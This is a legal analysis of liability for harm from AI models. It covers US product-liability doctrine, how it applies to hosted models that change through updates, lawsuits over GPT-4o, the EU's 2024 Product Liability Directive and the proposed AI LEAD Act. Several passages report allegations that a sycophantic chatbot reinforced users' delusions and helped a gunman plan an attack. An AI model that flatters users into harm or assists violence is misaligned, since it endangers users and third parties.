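Under section 2 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a product is defective only if it had the defect "at the time of sale or distribution". The defect can be a flaw in a single item, a missing warning, or a design with foreseeable risks that a reasonable alternative would have reduced.

Courts look at that moment largely out of fairness to manufacturers. A car maker should not have to pay because an owner neglected the brakes for ten years, or because someone later invented a better seat belt. In Robinson v Reed-Prentice, the maker of the plastic-molding machine won because the machine had been safe until the employer cut a hole in its gate. That reasoning does not protect a developer that alters its own model, so it would not help OpenAI if one of its updates made GPT-4o more dangerous.

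Section 10 covers dangers that come to light after the sale. A seller is liable for failing to warn if a reasonable seller would have done so. The seller must know, or have reason to know, of a substantial risk. The people who need the warning must be identifiable and probably unaware of the danger, and the seller must be able to reach them in time for them to act. The risk must also be serious enough to justify the effort of warning them.

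An early case of this kind, Comstock v General Motors (1959), concerned another Buick. General Motors learned soon after selling its 1953 models that their power brakes could fail. It sent repair kits to dealers but did not tell the owners. A car crushed a mechanic's leg in a dealer's workshop after a colleague forgot that its brakes did not work. Michigan's highest court held that the company should have warned the owners and that the mechanic could sue although he had bought nothing.

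A developer can usually meet these conditions more easily than a car maker could in 1953, because it knows who its customers are and can notify them on screen within minutes.

Section 11, on recalls, is much narrower. A seller has no duty to recall a dangerous product unless a government body orders it to under a statute or regulation, or the seller starts a recall voluntarily. It is then liable for harm if it carries out the recall carelessly. Recalls of physical goods are expensive, and the drafters thought regulators were better placed than juries to decide when they are worthwhile. That is a poor reason to excuse a developer, since OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day in April 2025. The rule also gives more protection to a seller that does nothing than to one that attempts a recall and makes mistakes.

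Some states depart from the Restatement. California, where most of the GPT-4o suits are, lets a plaintiff argue that a reasonable manufacturer would have recalled or repaired the product, even without a government order. This could help someone harmed by a version that OpenAI already knew was dangerous.

### Applying rules for goods to a hosted model

People sign up for ChatGPT once and then use whatever version is running. A court could date the sale to the sign-up, the release of each version, or even each answer. If it chose the sign-up in Alice Carrier's case, it would judge GPT-3.5, which gave her good advice. The release of each version seems the most sensible date, because that is when the developer decides what its users will receive. The Restatement leaves room for this, since "distribution" includes leasing a product or giving it away to promote a business. Courts would still have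 to decide how large a change must be to count as a new distribution. The January 2025 update to GPT-4o added more emojis, which seems too small a change to count, although Carrier's lawyers see it as part of a plan to build emotional attachment. The European Union's new directive avoids some of this difficulty by covering updates under the manufacturer's control.

The dangerous version may also be gone by the time of the trial. A lawyer can keep a broken wheel as evidence for years, but users of GPT-4o can keep only their conversations. These do not show how often the model would have given the same answer, or what the previous version would have written. After the Merced suit, OpenAI told reporters that the version involved was no longer available. It presumably meant that the public could no longer use it, and the company may still have the files.

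But even with those files, an expert could not exactly recreate a conversation, because ChatGPT's replies also depend on its stored memories of the user and on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. OpenAI first tried to fix the April 2025 update by changing that prompt. Plaintiffs therefore need an early order preserving the model, the instructions and the memories. Murphy's February order temporarily stopped them from filing discovery motions, which made such an order harder to get quickly.

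Repairing a model can also hurt people whom the defect never harmed. Replacing the wheel on one Buick does not affect other drivers, but a developer usually changes a hosted model for everyone at once. Some users described losing GPT-4o in August 2025 as losing a friend. A version that refused to discuss suicide at all might protect one person but turn away another who would have called a helpline if the model had suggested it. A developer that spends a few days testing a repair may therefore be acting carefully. It could warn its customers in the meantime, which costs much less and carries little risk.

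A deployer may not have chosen the version it is using. Developers commonly offer business customers a dated snapshot, which stays the same, and a general name that always points to the latest version. A software company that used the general name could have a new model answering its customers overnight. Choosing a snapshot only delays the problem, because developers eventually retire old ones. This weakens a developer's defense that the deployer tested the model and accepted it. The paper company in Losee could inspect the same boiler that later exploded, whereas a deployer may have tested a different version from the one that caused the harm.

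Federal courts exclude evidence of repairs made after an injury when a plaintiff offers it to show negligence or a defect. The same rule limits how Emma's family can use Google's new policy for schools. California's rule is narrower. In Ault v International Harvester (1974), the state's supreme court held that the exclusion applied to negligence but not to strict liability, and let the plaintiff show that the manufacturer had switched from an aluminum gearbox to an iron one after the accident. So if ChatGPT is a product, plaintiffs in the coordinated cases can use later repairs to support their strict liability claims. The April 2025 rollback is easier to use in the cases over the July and August deaths, because it happened before them and neither rule excludes it.

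Time limits also complicate these cases. California generally gives people two years to sue for an injury. Dependence on a chatbot can develop over many months and several versions, so the two years might start with the first symptoms, the last conversation, or the day the user had reason to suspect the chatbot. Some states also cut off product claims a fixed number of years after the first sale, such as 12 years from the initial purchase in North Carolina, regardless of when the injury happened. ChatGPT is too new for this to matter yet, but many of its users have never purchased it, so it may be unclear when the limit would start for them.

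### An example with dates

Suppose the developer in the clinic example releases version 1 of its model in January. The software company signs up that month, tests version 1 on questions from surgical patients and puts it into the app. On 1 March the developer replaces it with version 2, which people in trials preferred. On 10 March the patient asks about the swollen calf, reads in the app that some swelling is normal, and suffers the clot. On 15 March the developer releases version 3, which asks follow-up questions and directs such patients to hospital.

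If the sale took place in January, the patient loses under section 2 because version 1 was safe. If it took place on 1 March, the patient can argue that version 2 was defective and offer version 1 as the reasonable alternative design. Section 2 does not specify which date the court should use. The patient's lawyer would stress the word "distribution", and the developer would stress that the software company signed only one contract.

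Under section 10, the patient has to show that the developer knew or should have known of the danger before 10 March. If six clinics had complained by 5 March, the claim would be strong, because a clot can kill and the developer could have emailed every customer that day. If the first complaint arrived on 12 March, the patient would have to show that the developer should have found the fault within nine days, which would be difficult unless the developer's own tests had already revealed it.

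The patient has no claim under the recall rule in section 11, because no agency had ordered a recall and the developer did not begin to replace version 2 until after the injury. But a second patient might have a claim if they received the same bad advice on 16 March because the developer had carelessly left some customers on version 2.

In federal court, the patient could not use version 3 to prove that version 2 was defective, but in a California court they could do so for the strict liability claim. Either court could admit evidence of the 1 March change, because that change came before the injury.

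The patient would normally have two years from 10 March to sue in California. But they might at first blame only the clinic and learn much later that the developer had changed the model. In Fox v Ethicon (2005), a woman injured in an operation suspected her surgeon and only later learned that a surgical stapler might have caused the injury. The California Supreme Court held that the time limit on her stapler claim did not start until she had reason to suspect the stapler. The patient could make a similar argument.

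### Each release as a new act

The patient does not need a date of sale for a negligence claim. The developer replaced version 1 on 1 March, and a jury can consider whether a careful company would have done so. The patient can also argue that the developer was careless to leave version 2 running after the complaints of 5 March. Neither argument depends on whether the model is a product, or on whether the software company had a contract before or after the change.

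In a negligence case over OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, for example, a jury could decide whether it was reasonable to release the update despite testers' doubts and without a test for sycophancy. The jury would not have to find that OpenAI sold anything to anyone when it released the update.

The patient still has to prove that the change caused the bad reply. Suppose an expert puts the patient's exact question to each version 100 times, and version 1 misses the danger 5 times while version 2 misses it 40 times. If version 2 fails wherever version 1 would have failed, 35 of its 40 failures come from the change, so there is about an 88 percent chance that the change caused the bad reply. But if version 1 fails 20 times and version 2 fails 30 times, only 10 of the 30 come from the change, and the patient would probably lose on causation even though version 2 was clearly worse. Courts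 reason similarly in some toxic chemical cases, where they often want evidence that exposure at least doubled the risk.

Negligence also works less well when no single release was careless. If a developer made ten small updates and tested each one sensibly, the model could become dangerous without any one decision that a jury would condemn. The patient would have to argue that a careful developer would also have compared the tenth version with the first. Negligence helps little if the developer tested version 2 thoroughly but missed the problem, whereas a plaintiff in strict liability could at least point to the defect. The rule limiting evidence of later repairs also hurts a negligence claim more than a strict liability claim, at least in California.

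A claim based on a particular release does at least tell the patient's lawyers which weeks of the developer's records to request.

### People who never used ChatGPT

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut, on 5 August 2025. He had spent hundreds of hours talking to GPT-4o, which allegedly reinforced his belief that people close to him were spying on him and trying to kill him. Emily Lyons, who administers his estate, is suing in federal court over his death. First County Bank is suing on behalf of Adams's estate in the coordinated state proceeding over her death. Adams never talked to the chatbot, so only Lyons's suit is a user's claim.

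OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause Lyons's suit because of the state cases. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He decided only that the two cases could proceed side by side, and did not consider whether OpenAI owed a duty to Soelberg or Adams.

One of Seeborg's reasons still matters for people who never used the system. He wrote that a failure to warn depends on which risk the company knew about, and that the risk to Soelberg "may not be the same risk" as the one to Adams, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. OpenAI's explanation of the April update is better evidence of danger to users than to their relatives, since OpenAI mentioned mental health and over-reliance. But OpenAI also mentioned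 fueling anger and urging impulsive actions, which would help Adams's estate.

The Florida State University suits concern victims who had no connection with the user. Tiru Chabba, who worked for a food service company, was visiting the campus on business on 17 April 2025 when a student shot him dead. His widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI in May 2026. State authorities had said that ChatGPT gave the gunman information about when and where to find the most victims and about his gun and ammunition, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. CyberScoop reports that Chabba's family alleges the company put engagement and profit ahead of safeguards. OpenAI denies wrongdoing.

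In one suit over the shooting, OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn and could not have known the gunman's plan. Joshi has said publicly that OpenAI "knew this would happen" because it had happened before. In court she has argued that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. On duty, her best argument is that a company must not supply a product that helps someone plan a shooting, which does not require her to show that OpenAI should have called the police. Florida courts recognize a duty when a company's own activity creates a foreseeable zone of risk. OpenAI is right that it could hardly have foreseen this particular attack, but the Florida test concerns the general risk.

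California courts make a similar distinction. In Brown v USA Taekwondo (2021), the state's supreme court held that someone who did not contribute to a danger generally has no duty to protect others from it unless there is a special relationship. A plaintiff who claims only that OpenAI failed to raise the alarm therefore needs such a relationship, while one who claims that ChatGPT made the attack easier can argue that OpenAI contributed to the danger. Weirum v RKO General supports that argument, because the man who died had taken no part in the radio station's contest.

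Both arguments appear in suits over the February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself. The families allege that OpenAI's systems had flagged her account for gun violence and that the company failed to tell the authorities, according to Michigan Public (2026). They also allege that the version of ChatGPT she used was dangerously defective. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss in September.

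In December OpenAI argued that it does not have the duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). That duty comes from Tarasoff v Regents (1976), in which a patient told his therapist he meant to kill a young woman and later did. The comparison favors OpenAI because a therapist has a professional relationship with each patient, while a chatbot company has hundreds of millions of users. But if the account was flagged as the families describe, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that it could not have known.

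The two sides also disagree about how the updates affected Van Rootselaar's conversations. The plaintiffs say that changes in the fall of 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times, and that she complained about the newer updates after a series of cautious answers. The complete conversations should help settle this if the parties can tell which version produced each reply.

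The duty to warn after a sale does little for people like Chabba. Under section 10, the seller must be able to identify the people who need the warning, and nobody could have identified the future victims on a university campus. Warning the gunman would have been pointless. Adams's case is more promising, because she lived with Soelberg and he allegedly discussed her with the chatbot, but OpenAI would have had to read the conversations to know that she was in danger.

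A person who already knows of the danger can ask a court to act before anyone is hurt. In April 2026 a woman alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. Judge Harold Kahn in San Francisco ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was temporary and came from an emergency hearing, and Kahn did not have to decide whether OpenAI would owe her damages if the man attacked her.

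## The European Union's Product Liability Directive

A patient in the European Union with the same blood clot could sue the developer without showing that anyone had been careless. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), known as Directive 2024/2853, makes companies strictly liable for injuries from defective products and counts software as a product. The previous directive, from 1985, did not require a contract either, but its drafters had physical goods in mind and left it unclear whether software counted.

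The directive requires the 27 member states to change their own laws by 9 December 2026. The new rules apply to products that reach the EU market after 8 December. The original text said 9 December, but the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) corrected the date in May.

### Which countries are ready

Hungary passed its law implementing the directive in December 2025 and Lithuania in June 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Croatia and Slovakia have also finished implementing it, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), which covers central and south-eastern Europe. Nicolas reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) that Germany's parliament passed its law in October.

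In late November, Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland, Romania and Slovenia had drafted laws but not passed them. In late summer, Reed Smith found drafts in Belgium, Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, and only first steps in Estonia, France, Ireland and Latvia. The firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Some of these countries may have made progress since, but a government with no draft in September would have had little time to pass a law by December. Northern Ireland must also adopt the rules, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, although the United Kingdom has left the EU.

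If a country is late in putting the directive into national law, a patient there cannot rely on it directly against the developer, because an EU directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. The courts would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they could, and the patient might have a claim against the state for the delay. Bulgaria's draft law would cover products from 9 December even if parliament passes it later.

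### Who can sue, and whom

Article 5 gives a right to compensation to "any natural person" who suffers damage caused by a defective product, including the clinic's patient and people who never used the product. Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after long conversations with ChatGPT, would qualify if her estate could prove that a defect in the chatbot helped cause her death. Under Article 13, a third party's act does not reduce the company's liability when the defect also caused the harm. The drafters had in mind a hacker who exploits a security flaw, though, and a national court might well think a killing too remote from the chatbot's replies.

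In the clinic example, the software company is the manufacturer of the app. The clinic could also be one if it put its name on the app and presented itself as the maker. The developer is the manufacturer of a component, because Article 4 allows a component to be intangible. The developer is liable if the model was defective, the software company built it into the app or agreed to its inclusion, and the model made the app defective. Cardozo's doubt about whether an injured person could hold the maker of a component liable therefore does not arise under the Directive.

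The patient can recover the full amount from either company, which would be important if the software company went bankrupt. If the developer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue its EU importer or appointed EU representative.

The developer has a defense if it proves that the app's design, or the software company's instructions to the developer, caused the defect. If the software company's prompt told the model to calm patients and never alarm them, the developer could blame the app's design with some justification. That defense would be harder to prove if the model missed the clot when an expert asked it the question without the app's prompt.

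Fine-tuning can complicate the question of who counts as a model's manufacturer. Under Article 8, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes a manufacturer too. Modifications that the manufacturer authorizes are within its control. A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service has presumably authorized the result, so it could not easily argue that the customer had taken over responsibility for the model. A developer could more easily make that argument if someone altered its model without its agreement.

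### Contracts

Article 15 forbids any contract term that limits or excludes liability to the injured person. A liability cap on the app's sign-up page would not bind the patient, whether it protected the software company or its suppliers. National law cannot cap liability either, so Germany has had to drop its €85 million limit on total compensation for injuries from the same defect.

Companies can still arrange who pays in the end. If the patient collects everything from the developer, the developer can seek a contribution from the software company under national law, and an indemnity clause may help it do so. Under Article 12, a small business that supplies a software component can agree with the larger product's manufacturer that the manufacturer will not seek reimbursement from it. Neither arrangement affects what the patient can recover.

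### Software and information

Under the previous directive, a developer that ran its model in the cloud could argue that it sold a service rather than a product. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU wrote in the new directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, that software is a product however a company supplies it, including over the internet. They also classed providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

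The same recital excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. This gives developers an argument similar to the one that succeeded for American publishers in the mushroom case. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product.

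A developer could argue that "some swelling is normal" is also just bad advice. The patient can again reply that the app was responding to one person's symptoms. The recital also describes software as able to cause damage "through its execution", which fits the app quite well. The patient has the better argument, but the exclusion is broad enough that some national court will probably accept the developer's.

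A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges have to consider foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users, and any ability the product has to keep learning. An otherwise unsafe product is still defective if it comes with a warning, so the developer could not avoid liability by telling the software company that models make mistakes. A company that designs a product capable of unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes. Cecil Abungu wants American courts to take a similar view of foreseeability in negligence.

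It is less clear what the public may expect of a language model. Nobody could reasonably expect it to catch every blood clot, since doctors do not. If the app claims to spot danger signs, the patient can compare it to a smoke alarm that fails to sound, which the directive's recitals give as an example of a product that fails at its only purpose. If the app claims only to explain aftercare leaflets, the patient's case is weaker.

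### Damage and free software

The directive covers death and personal injury, including psychological harm that doctors recognize and certify. Emma's alleged crisis over AI Mode could qualify. It also covers the loss or corruption of data that the owner did not use for work, and damage to property unless the owner used it only for work. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law.

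The Directive does not cover pure economic loss, so the patient whose insurer refused to pay for the scan has no claim under it against anyone. Discrimination and breaches of privacy do not give rise to liability by themselves either.

Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model's weights for researchers would normally be exempt. A company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services may not be, because a free product can still be part of a commercial activity. Supplying software in exchange for personal data is commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Some open-weight models may also fail to qualify because their licenses restrict use, while the recitals describe open-source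 software as something anyone is free to run, study and change.

If the exemption applies, the patient loses the developer as a defendant but can still sue the software company, which is liable for a defect in free software that it built into its app.

### Updates and control

In the United States, courts ask whether a product was defective when the maker sold it. European manufacturers can similarly avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. But Article 11 removes this defense when the defect comes from software (including updates), a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe, connected digital services or substantial modifications, if these are still within the manufacturer's control.

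A manufacturer keeps control of its product as long as it can supply updates, itself or through someone else. It also has control over changes by others that it authorizes or consents to. A developer that hosts its model therefore remains in control even if it rarely updates the model. A developer that publishes its model's weights and cannot update the copies has a good argument that its control ended on release.

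The rule on missing updates is a little odd because the recitals state that the directive does not require updates. In effect, a company may stop supporting a product but must pay if the product then becomes unsafe and injures someone. The recitals mainly discuss missing updates that leave security flaws hackers could use. A developer might argue that the rule therefore does not cover bad medical advice, but Article 11 refers to updates "necessary to maintain safety" without limiting them to security flaws, and a recital cannot override an article.

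The rule is harder to apply when the developer releases a safer version of its model but the software company keeps its app on the old one. The directive's recitals excuse a manufacturer when the product's owner fails to install a safety update. The developer would still have to show that installing the update was beyond its control, which is difficult if it hosts both versions and could retire the dangerous one.

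Suppose that the software company launches its app in January 2027, the developer replaces the model on 1 March, and the new version injures a patient on 10 March. The developer cannot defend itself by proving that the January version was safe, because it replaced that version itself. The court does not need to choose a date of sale. The patient still has to prove that the March version was defective. The patient may use the January version's better answers as evidence, but under Article 7 the existence of a better version is not enough on its own.

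The result is less certain if the app reached the market before 9 December 2026. The old rules still apply to older products, although a substantial modification or update may bring one under the new rules, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial only if it creates or increases a danger and changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment. A developer that had always planned to replace its models could argue that it foresaw the change. If that argument succeeded, the 1985 directive would apply, and the patient would have to argue about whether a hosted model is a product at all.

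### Getting evidence

American plaintiffs usually obtain a company's documents through discovery, but many European countries have no comparable procedure. Under Article 9, a person who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees the documents or attends the hearing. It can also require the company to present technical material in an understandable form.

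The clinic's patient could probably make the claim plausible with a saved copy of the conversation and the hospital's records, and could then ask for the developer's test results on questions about clots. The directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties, so the patient would be wise to sue the developer and the software company together.

The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. But the court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence that it had to disclose, if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, as when a glass bottle explodes. A missing log that the law required the system to keep counts as a breach of a safety rule, which could help people harmed by AI systems. Adeline Smith, who was blinded by a soda bottle in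 New York, could easily have shown an obvious malfunction, but the patient could not show one from a bland sentence about swelling.

Once the defect is established, the court must presume that it caused the injury if the injury is a kind that such a defect typically causes. A clot that travels to the lungs after a failure to flag clot symptoms would fit this rule well.

If proof remains excessively difficult after disclosure, especially because of the case's technical complexity, the patient need only show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely. The recitals mention claims that would require explaining the inner workings of an AI system, and the patient does not have to explain what makes the system hard to understand. The company can rebut all of these presumptions. How much the "likely" standard helps patients will depend on how far it falls below a country's usual standard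 of proof. In Germany, where judges ordinarily have to be convinced that a fact is true, the difference could be large.

### What negligence still has to do

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's proven carelessness had caused what the system produced or failed to produce. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement.

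Claims outside the Product Liability Directive therefore depend on each country's own law. These include claims for the cost of the scan, discrimination without injury, a company's own losses, and harm from non-commercial open models, as well as claims that the clinic was careless in choosing the app or leaving patients alone with it.

National laws differ on these claims. In France, a person can recover financial loss from someone whose fault caused it, even without a contract between them. German negligence law mainly protects life, health, freedom and property, so the patient with the scan bill would usually need another basis for a claim. Wolf Theiss notes that product claims in Austria can arise from contracts with protective effect for third parties, which let some outsiders sue over a contract between others. The clinic's patient might use this doctrine against the software company,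 since the clinic bought the app for patients.

People can also still sue in negligence for harm that the directive covers. German courts have eased the claimant's burden of proof in such cases since 1968, when Germany's highest civil court ruled for a farmer whose chickens had died after a vaccination. Once the farmer had shown that the vaccine was defective, the manufacturer had to prove that it had not been at fault. The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive may therefore make little difference to a German patient suing a manufacturer, but a patient suing a careless deployer gets no such help with proof.

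### Objections from business and consumers

German business groups have particularly attacked the disclosure rules. DIHK's *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025), a statement from the chambers of commerce, argues that the rules contradict basic principles of German civil procedure, under which each side generally must produce its own evidence. It also warns that companies will need elaborate documentation to protect themselves against speculative disclosure requests.

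The requirement of a plausible claim and the limit on disproportionate orders address much of this concern. But an order can still be a real burden, because a court can make a company compile documents that did not exist before. That is easier to justify for a large AI developer, which should have tested its model anyway, than for a small firm making one component. The Bundesrat (2026), which represents Germany's states, drew particular attention to the burden on component makers.

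The Federation of German Industries also objects to the end of liability ceilings and fears legal uncertainty and abusive lawsuits, according to the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister, 2026). It wants courts to read the new rules narrowly. Abusive suits seem less likely in Germany than in the United States, since the losing side normally pays the winner's legal costs and courts do not award punitive damages. The complaint about uncertainty is stronger, because nobody knows yet how safe the public is entitled to expect a chatbot to be, and companies have to buy insurance before judges decide.

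Differences between countries add to the uncertainty. Governments may not make the rules stricter or more lenient except where the directive allows it, but Reed Smith found that Finland and Sweden had proposed less demanding wording for the test of excessive difficulty. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that such differences could encourage plaintiffs to sue in the country whose rules favor them most. EU rules limit this advantage because the law of the patient's home country will often apply wherever the case is heard. But disclosure is a matter of court procedure, so the choice of court could still affect what evidence a plaintiff can see.

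The European consumer organization BEUC campaigned to reverse the burden of proof, so that the manufacturer would have to show that its product was safe. Lawmakers chose not to go that far, reasoning that strict liability already relieves the injured person of proving fault. Their compromise is defensible for a product like a toaster, but BEUC's proposal looks more reasonable for a hosted model, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence and can run the tests cheaply.

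The European consumer organisation BEUC wanted to abolish the development risk defense, which protects a manufacturer if the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. Supporters say that without the defense, companies would avoid new technology. The directive narrows it by including knowledge that becomes available while the manufacturer still controls the product, so the developer of a hosted model must keep up with new research. The developer would also struggle to claim that nobody could have discovered a fault that appears when a tester asks the same question a hundred times. Finland has long disallowed the defense and will continue to do so, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

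## The AI LEAD Act and other American legislation

No US federal law specifies when an AI developer must compensate someone its model has harmed. The most comprehensive proposal is the *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937), which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat from Illinois, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced on 29 September 2025. Like the EU's directive, it would make developers strictly liable for defective AI systems, even to people with whom they had no contract, but it would also cover purely financial loss, which the directive does not.

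The bill has made little progress. Senators Peter Welch and Angus King signed on in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk, but in June PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it as in the Judiciary Committee. It will lapse if the current Congress does not pass it before ending on 3 January 2027. Durbin is retiring, but Hawley is staying in the Senate, and a new version would probably borrow heavily from this text.

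### What the patient could claim

Under section 101, a developer is liable if it designed an AI system without reasonable care, gave careless instructions or warnings, broke an express promise about the system, or distributed it in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. The claimant must also prove that this conduct was a proximate cause of the harm.

Only the claim over a dangerous defect imposes strict liability. It applies even if the developer took "all possible care" and had no contract with the claimant. Section 101 mentions contracts with the claimant only for this claim, so a developer might argue that the other claims require one. That argument should fail, because the bill defines a claimant as "any person" who sues and courts long ago stopped requiring a contract between the parties in negligence cases.

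The bill would help the clinic's patient considerably. Its findings describe AI systems as products, so the patient would not have to argue about whether a model is a service. The California social media plaintiffs lost their product claims on that issue. Section 101 does not list a duty of care among the elements a claimant must prove, so a developer sued by a stranger would have to rely mainly on disputing proximate cause, which juries usually decide. The absence of a duty element would also help people who never used the system, such as the families suing over the Florida State University shooting.

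If the developer had told the software company that its model reliably flagged the symptoms of a clot, the patient could apparently sue on that promise without having heard of it.

The bill counts "financial or reputational injury" as harm, so the patient with the unpaid $2,400 scan could sue the developer too. Courts have resisted such claims since Ultramares for fear of unlimited liability. The bill limits them, somewhat by accident, because section 301 gives the right to sue to individuals, classes of individuals and government attorneys general but not to companies, although the headings of sections 101 and 102 refer to harm to a "business or consumer". The patient's employer probably could not sue over lost work, but a million customers who received the same wrong price still could.

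Section 301 also lets a successful claimant recover legal fees, which American plaintiffs normally pay themselves. Claimants have four years to sue from when they should have discovered both the harm and its cause, compared with the usual two years in California.

However, the bill requires claimants alleging careless design to prove more than ordinary negligence law does. They have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed when the developer sold or distributed the system, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable", a phrase the bill does not define. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces part of the bill to a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group of state legislators and businesses, which may explain some of the protections for defendants.

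Read literally, the Act applies the alternative-design requirement to the careless-design claim but not to the strict liability claim. A patient might therefore win more easily without alleging carelessness. But a court could well decide that this was a drafting mistake and apply the requirement to both claims.

### Changes after release

A deployer becomes liable as a developer under section 102 if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. A substantial modification is a deliberate change that the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated, and that alters what the system is for or how it works.

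Suppose the software company fine-tunes the model on nurses' past messages, using a service the developer sells. The developer authorized this, so the change is not a substantial modification. The patient can still sue the software company, because the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who "designs, codes, produces" an AI system, and the app is an AI system. To win against the original developer, the patient would have to show that the model was defective before the fine-tuning.

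Under the bill, misuse depends on what the developer intended. If the developer's rules forbid unreviewed medical advice and a software company lets its app use the system to give it anyway, that company could be liable as a developer. When a developer specifies no intended use, courts would have to infer one from its target market and how it distributes the system. Developers would have a reason to write narrow lists of permitted uses while selling to everyone, and the bill has no rule for a developer whose advertising contradicts its list.

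The bill is weakest on developers' own updates. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* addresses systems that change after release by pointing to the bill's liability for deployers who alter or misuse them. But a substantial modification under the bill must be a change the developer did not authorize, so the developer's own updates do not qualify. Under the bill, as under the Restatement, a defect is judged "at the time of sale or distribution", but the bill does not specify whether a new version counts as a new distribution.

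In the earlier example, the developer could still argue that distribution took place in January, when the model was safe, and not on 1 March, when it released the version that failed the patient on 10 March.

The rule on warnings is even harder to apply. The claimant must show what the developer knew or should have foreseen when the system "left the developer's control", but a hosted model stays under the developer's control throughout. A court might consider everything the developer had learned by 10 March, which would help the patient, or it might treat January as the date of release. The bill also does not create a duty to warn people about dangers discovered later, so the patient would have to find that duty in state law.

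### The clinic and the contracts

Under section 302, a court must dismiss a deployer on request if the developer is in the case and can pay, and the deployer did not modify or misuse the system. The court would probably dismiss the clinic early, which is fair if the clinic only bought an app that seemed suitable.

It is less fair if the clinic ignored complaints about the app. The bill creates no claim for a deployer's ordinary carelessness, so the patient would have to sue the clinic under state negligence law. It is unclear whether the patient could keep the clinic in the same federal case, because the bill defines a liability action as one "based on any theory". The patient might have to bring two suits, and the defendant in each could blame the absent one.

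If the developer is insolvent or outside the court's reach, the deployer can be liable in its place. This would help people harmed by a company that cannot pay, or by a foreign model whose maker ignores American courts. But the definition of a deployer includes people who use an AI system for their own purposes, so a literal reading could make a private user pay for an insolvent developer's mistakes. No sensible judge would apply the rule that way, but the drafters should fix the wording.

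Section 201 would make contract terms unenforceable if they waive rights, rule out a forum or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability for harm the bill covers. The liability cap of $100 or a year's fees in OpenAI's consumer terms would almost certainly fail in a case of serious injury. The arbitration clause would probably fail too, since Congress can make exceptions to its own law favoring arbitration. It is less certain whether the section would void a business customer's promise to reimburse the developer, because such a promise does not reduce what the injured person recovers.

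Section 304 of the bill displaces state law only where the two conflict, and it lets states give people stronger protection. Under the bill, Emma's family could bring a federal strict liability claim even though North Carolina does not allow one in product cases. But the bill does not amend Section 230, and its finding that it works "without implicating expressive speech" would not bind a court deciding a First Amendment defense.

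### California's AB 316 and other state laws

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from raising the defense that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's alleged harm. It therefore covers every company in the clinic example. The law does not create a duty of care, and defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault.

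California's ban on arguing that the model acted on its own probably matters less in the clinic's case than it first appears. Bryan Choi already thought that a model's unpredictability was a poor argument for breaking the chain of causation. Developers can also still argue that nobody could have foreseen the model's reply, which is close to the same argument as the banned one, so California judges will have to decide where the ban ends. The law should matter more for AI agents, which act with less supervision.

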